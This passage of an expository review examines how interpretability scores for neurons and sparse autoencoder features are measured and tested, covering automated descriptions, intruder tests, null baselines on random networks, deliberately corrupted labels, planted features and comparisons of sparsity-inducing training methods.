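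On average, only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its description (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was activated by "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

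We would expect low recall if the neurons had meanings that their descriptions missed. However, the researchers counted any activation above zero, so some of the unexplained activity may have been too weak to matter. The original score did not predict these errors, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But all 300 neurons had high original scores, which would weaken any correlation.

Fitting a combination of 16 neurons with similar descriptions raised F1 to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. The improvement is therefore not further evidence for the descriptions, because a group of neurons can predict a concept well even if their descriptions contribute little.

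### Several descriptions for one neuron

One description may not cover a polysemantic neuron, so some methods write several. PRISM always writes five, whereas *NeuronScope* lets the number vary. In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites a representative description from each group for up to five rounds. In each round it proposes eight versions, and a smaller language model scores them by simulation.

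The researchers applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Depending on the layer, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average simulation score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

These gains don't show that several descriptions are better than one, because the main comparison is with a version of the system that skips the rewriting step but produces just as many descriptions. Some of the improvement may also come from selection. The paper defines the score on a validation set, and if the same texts were used to choose among up to 40 versions, the winner's score would be somewhat inflated.

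The number of meanings is even harder to interpret, because a count of descriptions can overstate polysemanticity even if each description predicts activations fairly well. For one Llama neuron, an earlier method produced a single description, the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of the same idea. Another neuron has six descriptions, of which three concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment in program code.

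### Scoring without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, leave out the description so that a judge's skill at writing one doesn't affect the score. In their intruder test, the judge sees five short texts, four that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and must pick out the intruder. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

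They tried this on 105 SAE features from a small language model and served as the human judges themselves. Their average accuracy was 64%, rising to 78% when the four texts came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with the human scores at 0.83. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.52.

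The intruder test is sensitive to polysemanticity, but less than one might expect. Imagine a judge who always recognises when two texts share a meaning, and who picks at random among the texts that match no other. If the meanings are equally common, the expected accuracy is:

| Number of meanings | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 29% |

When a unit has two meanings, the four texts often split two and two, so the intruder is the only text that doesn't match another. The judge has to guess only when they split three and one. A unit with two clear meanings can therefore score higher than a unit with one vague meaning, and the average of 64% is compatible with either kind of unit.

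In another version, all five texts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If a feature had one meaning and was either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and accuracy should stay near the 20% expected from guessing. When four texts came from the top tenth of activation strengths and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time, so for many features weak activations look different from strong ones.

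Paulo and Belrose also compared the intruder test with two simplified forms of simulation that still need a description of the unit. In detection, a language model judges whether a text contains anything that activates the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate the unit. Across features, human accuracy on the intruder test correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores.

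A cheaper alternative uses an embedding model to test whether activating texts are more similar to one another than to other texts. The test's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human accuracy when the researchers used a standard embedding model, and 0.78 after they trained the model on examples with highlighted tokens. They suspect that standard models can't interpret the highlighting.

### Verdicts, descriptions and predictions from GPT-5.4

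Dravid and colleagues combined all three tasks in June 2026. For each neuron, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images, out of 50,000 generated ones, that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps showing where it was active. GPT-5.4 gave a yes-or-no judgment of whether a single visual feature explained the activity, along with a short description. At each model size, they tested five separate sets of 100 Rosetta neurons, which closely match a neuron in an independently trained model, and five sets of 100 other neurons.

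In tests with 2 to 50 images, the judge gave fewer monosemantic verdicts as it saw more images, but the decline began to level off at around 20. This may be because 20 images are usually enough to include a fairly common second meaning. If a second meaning accounts for a fifth of a neuron's strongest images, and the meanings are randomly mixed, it will be missing from 64% of sets of two images but only about 1% of sets of 20. A meaning that accounts for one image in 20 would still be missing from 36% of sets of 20. The gap between Rosetta neurons and the others stayed about the same however many images the judge saw.

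To check the judge, the researchers gave it ten new images for each of 500 randomly chosen neurons, in five runs of 100. Five were the images that activated the neuron most after the original 20, and five were chosen at random from the bottom half of the neuron's activations. GPT-5.4 had to pick the ones that would activate the neuron, without heatmaps. Its accuracy was 79%, against 50% for guessing. Precision was 0.87 and recall 0.70, so it typically found three or four of the five activating images and included a wrong one for about half of the neurons.

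This result supports the judge's descriptions more than its verdicts, because the verdict could change without affecting the accuracy. GPT-5.4 could identify all five images if it described a neuron as responding to "lipstick or wild boars" and called it polysemantic. It could do just as well if it called the same neuron monosemantic on the grounds that both are "glossy, dark-edged shapes". The images that the judge missed might show a second meaning it had overlooked, or they might be unclear examples of the first.

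The test is also fairly easy, because it contrasts images from the top of a neuron's activation range with images from the bottom half. The human experiments with less extreme images suggest that accuracy would be lower for images in between. The judge could still see the original 20 images, so it could have matched the new ones to them by appearance without relying on its description.

The judge could call a neuron monosemantic even if its feature was hard to name, which may also have raised the number of monosemantic verdicts. Some real features are hard to name, especially textures, so a stricter rule would wrongly reject them. But almost any 20 photographs have some vague quality in common, and nobody else can test a pattern that the judge can't name. The question in the instructions was also whether a single feature explained all the images, and that wording encourages a judge to look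 for one.

### Which neurons become more selective in larger models

Dravid and colleagues mainly used these verdicts to compare models of different sizes. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 called a larger share of Rosetta neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of other neurons. This happened in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and models that generate images. The kurtosis results for language models suggest the same trend.

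Rosetta neurons also make up a smaller share of larger models. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. The researchers explain both trends by features competing for neurons. A larger network can give more of its important features their own neurons, and different networks tend to do this for the same features. The many less important features remain in superposition, mixed differently in each network.

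Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this result. If matching between models picks out the clearest neurons, and a smaller share of neurons match in larger models, the average Rosetta neuron will look clearer even if neurons in general haven't changed. But this would also leave more fairly clear neurons unmatched, which should raise the average clarity of the unmatched group, and in the image models that average fell.

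The finding also fits the earlier human experiments, in which larger models were no easier to interpret. Those experiments used randomly chosen units, most of which were probably not Rosetta neurons. An evaluator who averages over all the neurons in a large model could likewise miss an improvement in a small group of them.

DINOv3 is an exception, because its number of Rosetta neurons does not rise steadily with size. Its training resembles DINOv2's but adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of its internal representations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were better at locating DINOv3's features than DINOv2's, and the paper notes that DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features. The two models also differ in other ways,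 so neither study isolates the effect of the constraint.

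## Testing whether a score can be trusted

A judge that predicts activations well can still miscount a neuron's meanings, so a score needs checks beyond prediction. Four tests are useful:

| Test | What the evaluator does | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Computes the score where the structure is absent, for example in an untrained network | A high score isn't evidence that training produced the structure |
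| Stability | Repeats the measurement with a new random seed, or changes a setting that shouldn't matter | Differences no larger than the resulting changes can't be interpreted |
| Deliberate errors | Makes a description or a set of labels wrong on purpose | The score can't separate good descriptions from bad ones |
| Known answer | Applies the score where the true features are known | The score measures something other than its name suggests |

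Passing one test doesn't make up for failing another. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that an arbitrary but repeatable number would look reliable. For instance, a neuron's position in its layer never changes, but it has nothing to do with meaning.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built a null baseline into the score itself. They studied neurons in the last two blocks of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, embedded them with CLIP, and sorted the embeddings into two to five groups. They then computed three numbers:

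- *S* measures how well the groups separate. If *a* is a patch's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). *S* is the average silhouette, for whichever number of groups makes it highest.
- *Q* measures how well the groups match the class labels of the images. It is the mutual information between group and label, rescaled to run from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match).
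- *D* measures how easy the groups are to name. CLIP compares each group's average embedding with 1,602 text prompts, and *D* is the average gap between the best match and the second-best.

Gupta and Kumar calibrate each component by recomputing it on 20 randomised versions of the data. They subtract the mean of the random results from the component's original value, divide by their standard deviation, and apply the logistic function. A component at chance becomes 0.5, and one far above chance approaches 1. The index is the product of the three calibrated components, so a neuron with all three at chance has an index of 0.125.

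Multiplying the three components is meant to give a high score only when all three agree, but a component at chance only halves the index. A neuron with two components near 1 and the third at chance scores 0.5, while a neuron one standard deviation above chance on all three scores only 0.39. The logistic function also shrinks differences between high values, since a component 5 standard deviations above chance becomes 0.993 and one 10 standard deviations above becomes 0.99995. The index therefore reflects confidence that some structure exists more than how different the meanings are.

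The index separated real neurons from the null with an AUC of 0.987 in the last block and 0.940 in the block before it. The running text gives 0.599 for the last block, apparently a misprint, since the introduction gives about 0.99.

### A null that changes nothing

The null for *S* is doubtful. Gupta and Kumar rotate all of a neuron's patch embeddings together by a random amount and recompute the silhouette, but a rotation doesn't change the distances or angles between the embeddings. For example, four embeddings at −5°, 5°, 85° and 95° form two clear groups with an average silhouette of 0.98, and rotating them all by 30° leaves it at 0.98. The clustering algorithm also depends only on distances, so it finds the same groups, apart from the effect of its random starting point. The mean of the null then equals the neuron's own score, and the calibrated component is about 0.5 for every neuron,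 whether it has two clear groups or none.

The reported results don't fit this procedure. *S* alone separated real neurons from the null with an AUROC of 1.000, but a rotation null should give about 0.5. The paper correctly says that rotations preserve distances, but it also wrongly says that they destroy the geometric structure *S* measures. The experiment presumably used some other procedure, which makes the 0.987 hard to interpret.

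The null for *Q* does change the data, by shuffling the group assignments, but it may be too easy to beat. CLIP places images of the same class close together, so even 50 patches chosen without regard to any neuron would probably form groups that match the labels better than shuffled groups do. Beating this null therefore shows only that CLIP recognises classes.

A more informative null would apply the rotation earlier, to the network's own activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists such rotations among nulls that take little compute. A rotated layer contains the same information, but each of its coordinates is a random mixture of neurons. If those mixtures score as high as the neurons, the score is not evidence that the neurons are special, as happened when Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random directions of BERT.

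### Unstable rankings and ambiguous scores

The index's rankings of neurons depend heavily on how many patches are used, though Gupta and Kumar describe them as robust. When they used the 10 strongest patches instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the original. With 40 patches the correlation was 0.42, so removing a fifth of the patches was enough to reorder most of the neurons. When the researchers replaced CLIP's text encoder with another version, the old and new values of *D* for 200 neurons also had a correlation of about 0.21. The index might still be usable for comparing averages over thousands of neurons, but it is a poor way to identify individual polysemantic ones.

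A high index is ambiguous even when it is stable. *D* does not compare the groups with one another, so it is high if every group matches "dog" far better than anything else, even though all the groups then have the same name. The prompts also cover 267 concepts, each phrased six ways. Unless the calculation combines the phrasings, the best and second-best matches may be the same concept, and the gap between them would then measure a difference in wording.

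These problems affect the main finding, that neurons in the last block score higher than those in the block before. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. But *Q* and *D* are higher when groups match object classes and have clear names, and later layers respond more to whole objects and their parts. A neuron that mixed two textures with no obvious names could be just as polysemantic as one that mixed two objects, yet score much lower.

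A low index doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic either. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the 50 strongest patches may miss meanings that activate a neuron only moderately, and that their clustering method assumes compact groups. A second meaning may also be missing from the labels and prompts. If a neuron responds to 20 unrelated things, its patches may form no clear groups, which would lower *S* even though the neuron is highly polysemantic.

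The researchers also tested the groups by pasting patches into images. For ten high-scoring neurons, they replaced the most active patch in an image with another from the same group, and activation rose by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range. Activation fell when the replacement came from a different one of the neuron's groups. They take this as evidence that the groups are real, but the fall is odd for a polysemantic neuron. All the groups come from the patches that activate the neuron most, so a patch from any of them should activate it strongly. The pasted patch may have fitted badly with the rest of the image.

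### Scores on untrained networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that kind of error. Neural networks pose a harder problem, because a result can be far above chance and still no better than the result from a network with random weights.

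Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted SAEs to several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
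- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in small models.

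A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a feature for that token. One feature in a randomised model responded to "small" and another to "tasks". Such features are easy to describe and predict, which helps explain why they score well even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues then used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features, such as one that responded to phrases about economic development, responded to many tokens but still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The average score didn't show this difference between the trained and randomised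 models.

Researchers debated the result in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One reply blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection. Another noted that the sample random-network features in the paper's appendix each responded to a single token, the easiest kind to describe. It also cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make sense of the others. A less reassuring reply suggested that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model.

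Most of these replies defend SAEs rather than the score. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove SAEs have found what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs miss it. They cite earlier work in which SAEs did much better on trained transformers than on random ones when the data came from chess games. The failure therefore depends on the data, and text may be especially prone to it because individual words already carry meaning.

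The result's implications for neurons are less clear. Fitting an SAE to the activations can find single-token directions, whereas a neuron in an untrained network is a random direction. But training methods that make neurons sparse could narrow this difference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the largest activations and reports a score of 0.866 for its neurons, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. Scoring an untrained network with the same sparsity would show how much of the 0.866 could come from simple word detectors that need no training.

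### Freezing part of the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. A language model described 200 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions scored 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and about 0.87 for a version whose output directions had to stay close to random starting points.

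This comparison is weaker than it looks, because directions counted as "close" still had considerable room to learn. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a learned component of length up to 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a stricter version that froze the encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So the score can detect severe randomisation, even though it barely separates a fully trained SAE from a partly random one.

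Such tests don't need many random versions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that with *B* random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05 in a single comparison between models. But if an evaluator tested each of the 2,048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, about 98 would reach that level by chance.

### Repeating the measurement and the training

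To see how much scores vary by chance, Chanin ran each test in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks, five times on one publicly available SAE, using different random seeds. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. From this, Chanin calculated that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

Another benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, removes the SAE features that matter most to a classifier for one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories are unaffected. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference between scores was 0.083, so a single run is almost useless for comparing two SAEs.

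These margins cover only repeated scoring of the same SAE. Chanin also trained four slightly different kinds of SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four kinds, and automated interpretability wasn't one of them. On several scores, a different kind came first in each of the three training runs. Anyone comparing two training methods therefore has to repeat the training as well as the scoring.

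### Making the labels wrong on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues damaged correct labels in two ways to imitate descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels, and the extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests.

Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 inputs out of 10,000 that contain its concept. With the correct labels, every measure in the table is 1. The middle columns give each measure's value after each kind of damage to the labels. The last two columns give the share of neurons for which the measure fell by more than 0.001, averaged over eight sets of neurons from image and language models in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments.

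| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 | 24% | 70% |
| Share of active inputs that have the label | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Share of labelled inputs that are active | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Mask overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
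| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99% | 100% |

A measure passed only if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests and in simulations with ideal neurons. Of the measures in the table, only F1, mask overlap and correlation passed. Accuracy failed both tests. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs contained the concept, losing half the labels would lower accuracy by 0.0005. The AUC in the table, which the paper calls "inverse AUC", failed on missing labels. The reverse version, which uses the label to predict whether the neuron is active, failed on extra labels.

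The missing-labels test matters most for polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars but its description mentions only lipstick, the effect is the same as removing the labels for boars. A measure that fails this test can give such a description a nearly perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated inputs share this weakness, because inputs generated from a description never include examples of what the description leaves out. This applies to PRISM, which checks a description with texts written to fit it.

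A sound measure can also fail because of the inputs chosen. Correlation passed the extra-labels test when the researchers used all the inputs, but failed when they used 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the test adds 100 false labels. A random sample of 25 inputs would include none of these 78% of the time, so the measure usually couldn't detect the error. Bills and colleagues' original simulation score mixes strong and random texts in the same way, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions with high scores.

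Random errors are artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced the extra labels with a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog". They consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

Testing scores that don't use descriptions requires a different kind of deliberate error. An evaluator could take two neurons that respond to clearly different things, combine half of the inputs that most strongly activate each, and score the result as if it came from one neuron. A polysemanticity score should rise for nearly every such pair. If it doesn't, a low score for a real neuron is weak evidence that the neuron responds to only one thing.

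### Planted features

Researchers can also create data whose true features they know, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They fitted four kinds of SAE, each with the right number of features. When all the true features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

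When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the planted data more realistic by letting features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. Chanin used a version with 16,384 features to test the benchmarks, comparing each one's ranking of SAEs with how well the SAEs recovered the planted directions. The correlation was 0.70 for sparse probing, which checks how well a few SAE features can identify a concept, when the test used a single SAE feature and a single planted concept. It was −0.03 for targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting.

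The spurious correlation removal benchmark trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male, then checks whether removing SAE features can stop the classifier from confusing them. Chanin included a perfect SAE, built directly from the planted features, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Planted features can't test automated interpretability or similarity scores such as Clarity, which are among the most common ways of judging neurons. The features are artificial and don't correspond to any words or pictures, so there is nothing for a language model to describe or an embedding model to compare.

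### Transformers with known circuits

One way round this is to train a small transformer to follow a known algorithm. Researchers have done this for simple tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. During training, they ran the network on two inputs and copied one component's activations from one run into the other. They made the same swap in the reference algorithm and penalised the network if its output differed from the algorithm's. This pushed each component to do the step assigned to it. To encourage polysemanticity, they made several tasks share the same MLP.

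The known answer here is only approximate, because the training determines which tasks pass through an MLP but not how those tasks are distributed across its neurons. Each neuron might still be used for only one task. The researchers hoped that polysemantic neurons would emerge but hadn't yet checked whether they did. They also noted that if an SAE failed to find the expected features, the SAE might have missed them or the training might not have produced them.

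### How far the results carry over

Failure on planted data is stronger evidence than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound because it guarantees that features are directions that add together, and an SAE that fails under those conditions is unlikely to work in a real model. Likewise, a score that fails on planted data is unlikely to be reliable on a real network. A score that succeeds may still fail there, because real features may not be single directions, or may occur together in ways nobody thought to simulate.

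The result also depends on how the synthetic data is generated. Across reasonable variations of the synthetic model, the correlation between scores on the spurious correlation removal benchmark and the true quality of the SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only the most favourable version would have concluded that the benchmark was excellent.

Some neurons in real networks have known meanings, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Oikarinen and colleagues used these output neurons to compare measures. Training gives each one a single labelled class to detect, so they can show whether a measure identifies the correct description of a neuron with one meaning, but not whether it would detect a second meaning.

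## Comparing a specially trained model with an ordinary one

A score that passes every check can still mislead if the two models differ in more than the training method. The specially trained model may also have trained for longer or have more neurons to choose from, and either difference could improve its score.

### What to hold equal

An evaluator can compare the two models at equal compute or at equal loss. Equal compute shows how much the method reduces performance. Equal loss, which may require an ordinary model that is smaller or stopped training early, rules out the possibility that the specially trained model's neurons look clearer only because it has learned less. The two comparisons can disagree because training length itself affects interpretability. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), the interpretability score of an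 ordinary model trained on chess games kept rising after its loss had levelled off. Stopping an ordinary model early may therefore make its neurons look less interpretable than they would after full training.

Some conditions apply in either case:

- Train each kind of model several times, from different random starting weights.
- Use the same training data, and score the neurons on the same inputs with the same judge.
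- Compare the same layers, or report all of them.
- Choose neurons at random instead of showing the best ones.
- Hide from human raters which model each neuron came from.
- Decide how to count dead neurons before looking at the results.

The number of training runs limits how certain a comparison can be. Even if every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other, a rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 with three runs of each and 0.03 with four. Scoring more neurons from one pair of networks can't replace these runs, because it only makes the estimate for that pair more precise.

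The scoring procedure also has to be identical, because it can affect scores more than the difference under study. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each source contributed to the variance in scores. For one score in the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. In the larger Apertus-8B, the design accounted for 11% at most. These shares are for individual features. Averaging over 250 features reduces random noise by a factor of about 16, so averages are safer to compare than individual scores. But averaging doesn't help when a change of dataset shifts all the features together. The average of the same score in Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four datasets.

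The results of a careful comparison between two models may not generalize to other models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies 61 models that researchers trained to have particular quirks, using seven training methods and two base architectures. Even when the quirks appeared equally often in the models' behaviour, measured interpretability depended strongly on the training method. The ranking of training methods rarely carried over to another kind of quirk or another architecture.

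### The trade-off curve

Most training-time methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the weight of a penalty. An evaluator can train a model at each of several settings and plot performance against interpretability to get a trade-off curve. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. If the evaluator compares only one setting of each method, a method may appear to lose little performance only because its designer chose a mild setting.

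*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* adds that the evaluator has to decide beforehand how much performance is worth giving up. The answer may change with model size. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger versions of an interpretable model separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly. This is a company's account of interpretable models, and it doesn't show how their advantage over ordinary models changes with size.

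The final result should come from tests that weren't used to choose the setting. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI coding agents designed predictive models that had to be both accurate and easy to interpret. Some models scored well on the interpretability tests used during development because the models' text contained the answers. The researchers therefore based their trade-off curves on 157 tests that weren't used during development.

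### Four levels of evidence

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* belongs to a series of essays from 2026 that also includes an experiment, told in *Training for Interpretability*. The series proposes testing a model at four levels, each of which can miss something important:

| Level | What the evaluator measures | What it can miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Perplexity on new text | Everything about the neurons, since two models can predict equally well with very different internals |
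| Representation | Share of neurons active per input, and the entropy of each neuron's activation across categories | Meanings outside the categories, and improvements that come only from silencing neurons |
| SAEs fitted afterwards | Number of SAE features active per input, and reconstruction error | Whether the neurons themselves are clear, since an SAE may separate features that the neurons mix |
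| Adversarial tests | Whether the apparent meanings hold up on inputs chosen to break them | Whether the neurons are useful for understanding ordinary inputs |

The experiment covers every level except the adversarial tests, which the author did not run.

### An experiment on children's stories

The author trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps each on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. Each model had six layers and about 30 million parameters. A standard model of this shape has 9,216 MLP neurons. The author compared an ordinary model with models trained using four other methods, trying two or three strengths of each method but training only one model per setting.

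The table shows the settings the essay describes in the most detail. A negative change in the entropy score means the neurons became less polysemantic. For the last column, the author judged whether each of 20 neurons was monosemantic by looking at its ten strongest inputs.

| Method | Perplexity | Change in entropy score | Monosemantic by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 |
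| TopK, keeping 10% of neurons | 20.5 | −30% | 9 of 20 |
| Entropy penalty | about 20.3 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| Activation penalty (L1) | about 22.8 | −5% | not reported |
| Decorrelation penalty | about 21.3 | +15% | 4 of 20 |

The decorrelation penalty reduced the correlation between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. The author points out that uncorrelated neurons can still mix unrelated things, as in the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees. This explains why decorrelation might not help, but not why it would make neurons more polysemantic. There was only one run per setting, so the 15% increase in polysemanticity could be due to chance. It could also be because the model learned less, since its perplexity was higher too. Testing an ordinary model with a perplexity of 21.3 would help distinguish these explanations.

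The L1 penalty reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, but it raised perplexity considerably and had little effect on the entropy score. The author suggests that it made all the activations smaller without making neurons more selective. That would fit the small change in entropy, because shrinking every activation by the same factor leaves entropy unchanged. Yang and colleagues also tried L1 but dropped it because they found it hard to tune and ineffective at reducing the number of active neurons. However, a sparsity penalty raised Clarity in all four of Dreyer and colleagues' image classifiers, so these failures don't rule out activation penalties in general.

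The entropy penalty is the only method here that trains directly on the score used to judge it. A 20% improvement in that score is therefore weak evidence until a different measure confirms it, and the difference between 7 clear neurons and 5 is too small to confirm it. When the penalty was a hundred times stronger than the best setting, perplexity rose sharply and the entropy score became worse than the ordinary model's.

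TopK and the entropy penalty are both on the Pareto frontier, because TopK has the better entropy score and the entropy penalty has the lower perplexity. On a straight line between the ordinary model and TopK, an increase of 0.5 in perplexity would bring a 21% reduction in the entropy score, almost exactly what the entropy penalty achieved. Which method is better therefore depends on how much of an increase in perplexity one will accept, although the essay calls TopK the clear winner. The essay gives TopK's increase in perplexity as 3.5% in one place and about 5% in another, and the perplexities support the 3.5% figure.

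### How silent neurons affect the result

About 35% of the neurons in the TopK model never activated on the validation data, and the essay gives no rule for scoring them. Suppose the average entropy is 1 both for the neurons in the ordinary model and for the live neurons in the TopK model. If each dead neuron counts as 0, the TopK model's average is 0.65. That is a 35% drop, larger than the 30% reported, even though no neuron has become less polysemantic. Under that rule, the reported 30% drop, to 0.70, would mean that the live neurons had become about 8% more polysemantic. If the author instead left out the dead neurons, the live ones did average 30% lower.

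TopK can also lower the entropy of live neurons without training having changed what they detect. Neuron A, described earlier, gave 70% of its activation to one category and 10% to each of three others. If TopK removes the weak responses, the neuron's entropy falls from 1.36 bits to 0. An evaluator could measure this effect by keeping only the largest 10% of the ordinary model's activations for each input and computing the score again. Only an improvement beyond that would be evidence that training had changed the neurons.

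Dead neurons complicate the hand check too. If 35% of a network's neurons are dead, a random sample of 20 would contain seven dead ones on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 5,500. Dead neurons have no activating inputs to inspect, so the author presumably sampled only live ones. If so, the 45% of sampled neurons that were clear correspond to about 29% of all neurons in the network, compared with 25% in the ordinary model if it had no dead neurons. TopK may have raised the share of clear neurons more by removing unclear ones than by creating clear ones.

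### How many neurons to inspect

In the hand check, nine of 20 neurons were monosemantic with TopK and five of 20 with ordinary training. If the two models had the same share of monosemantic neurons, a difference at least this unlikely would arise about 32% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.32). The estimated difference is 20 percentage points, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 49.

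The number of neurons needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the true shares of monosemantic neurons. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With shares of 25% and 45%, *n* is about 86. Detecting a difference half as large, between 25% and 35%, would take about 326 neurons per group.

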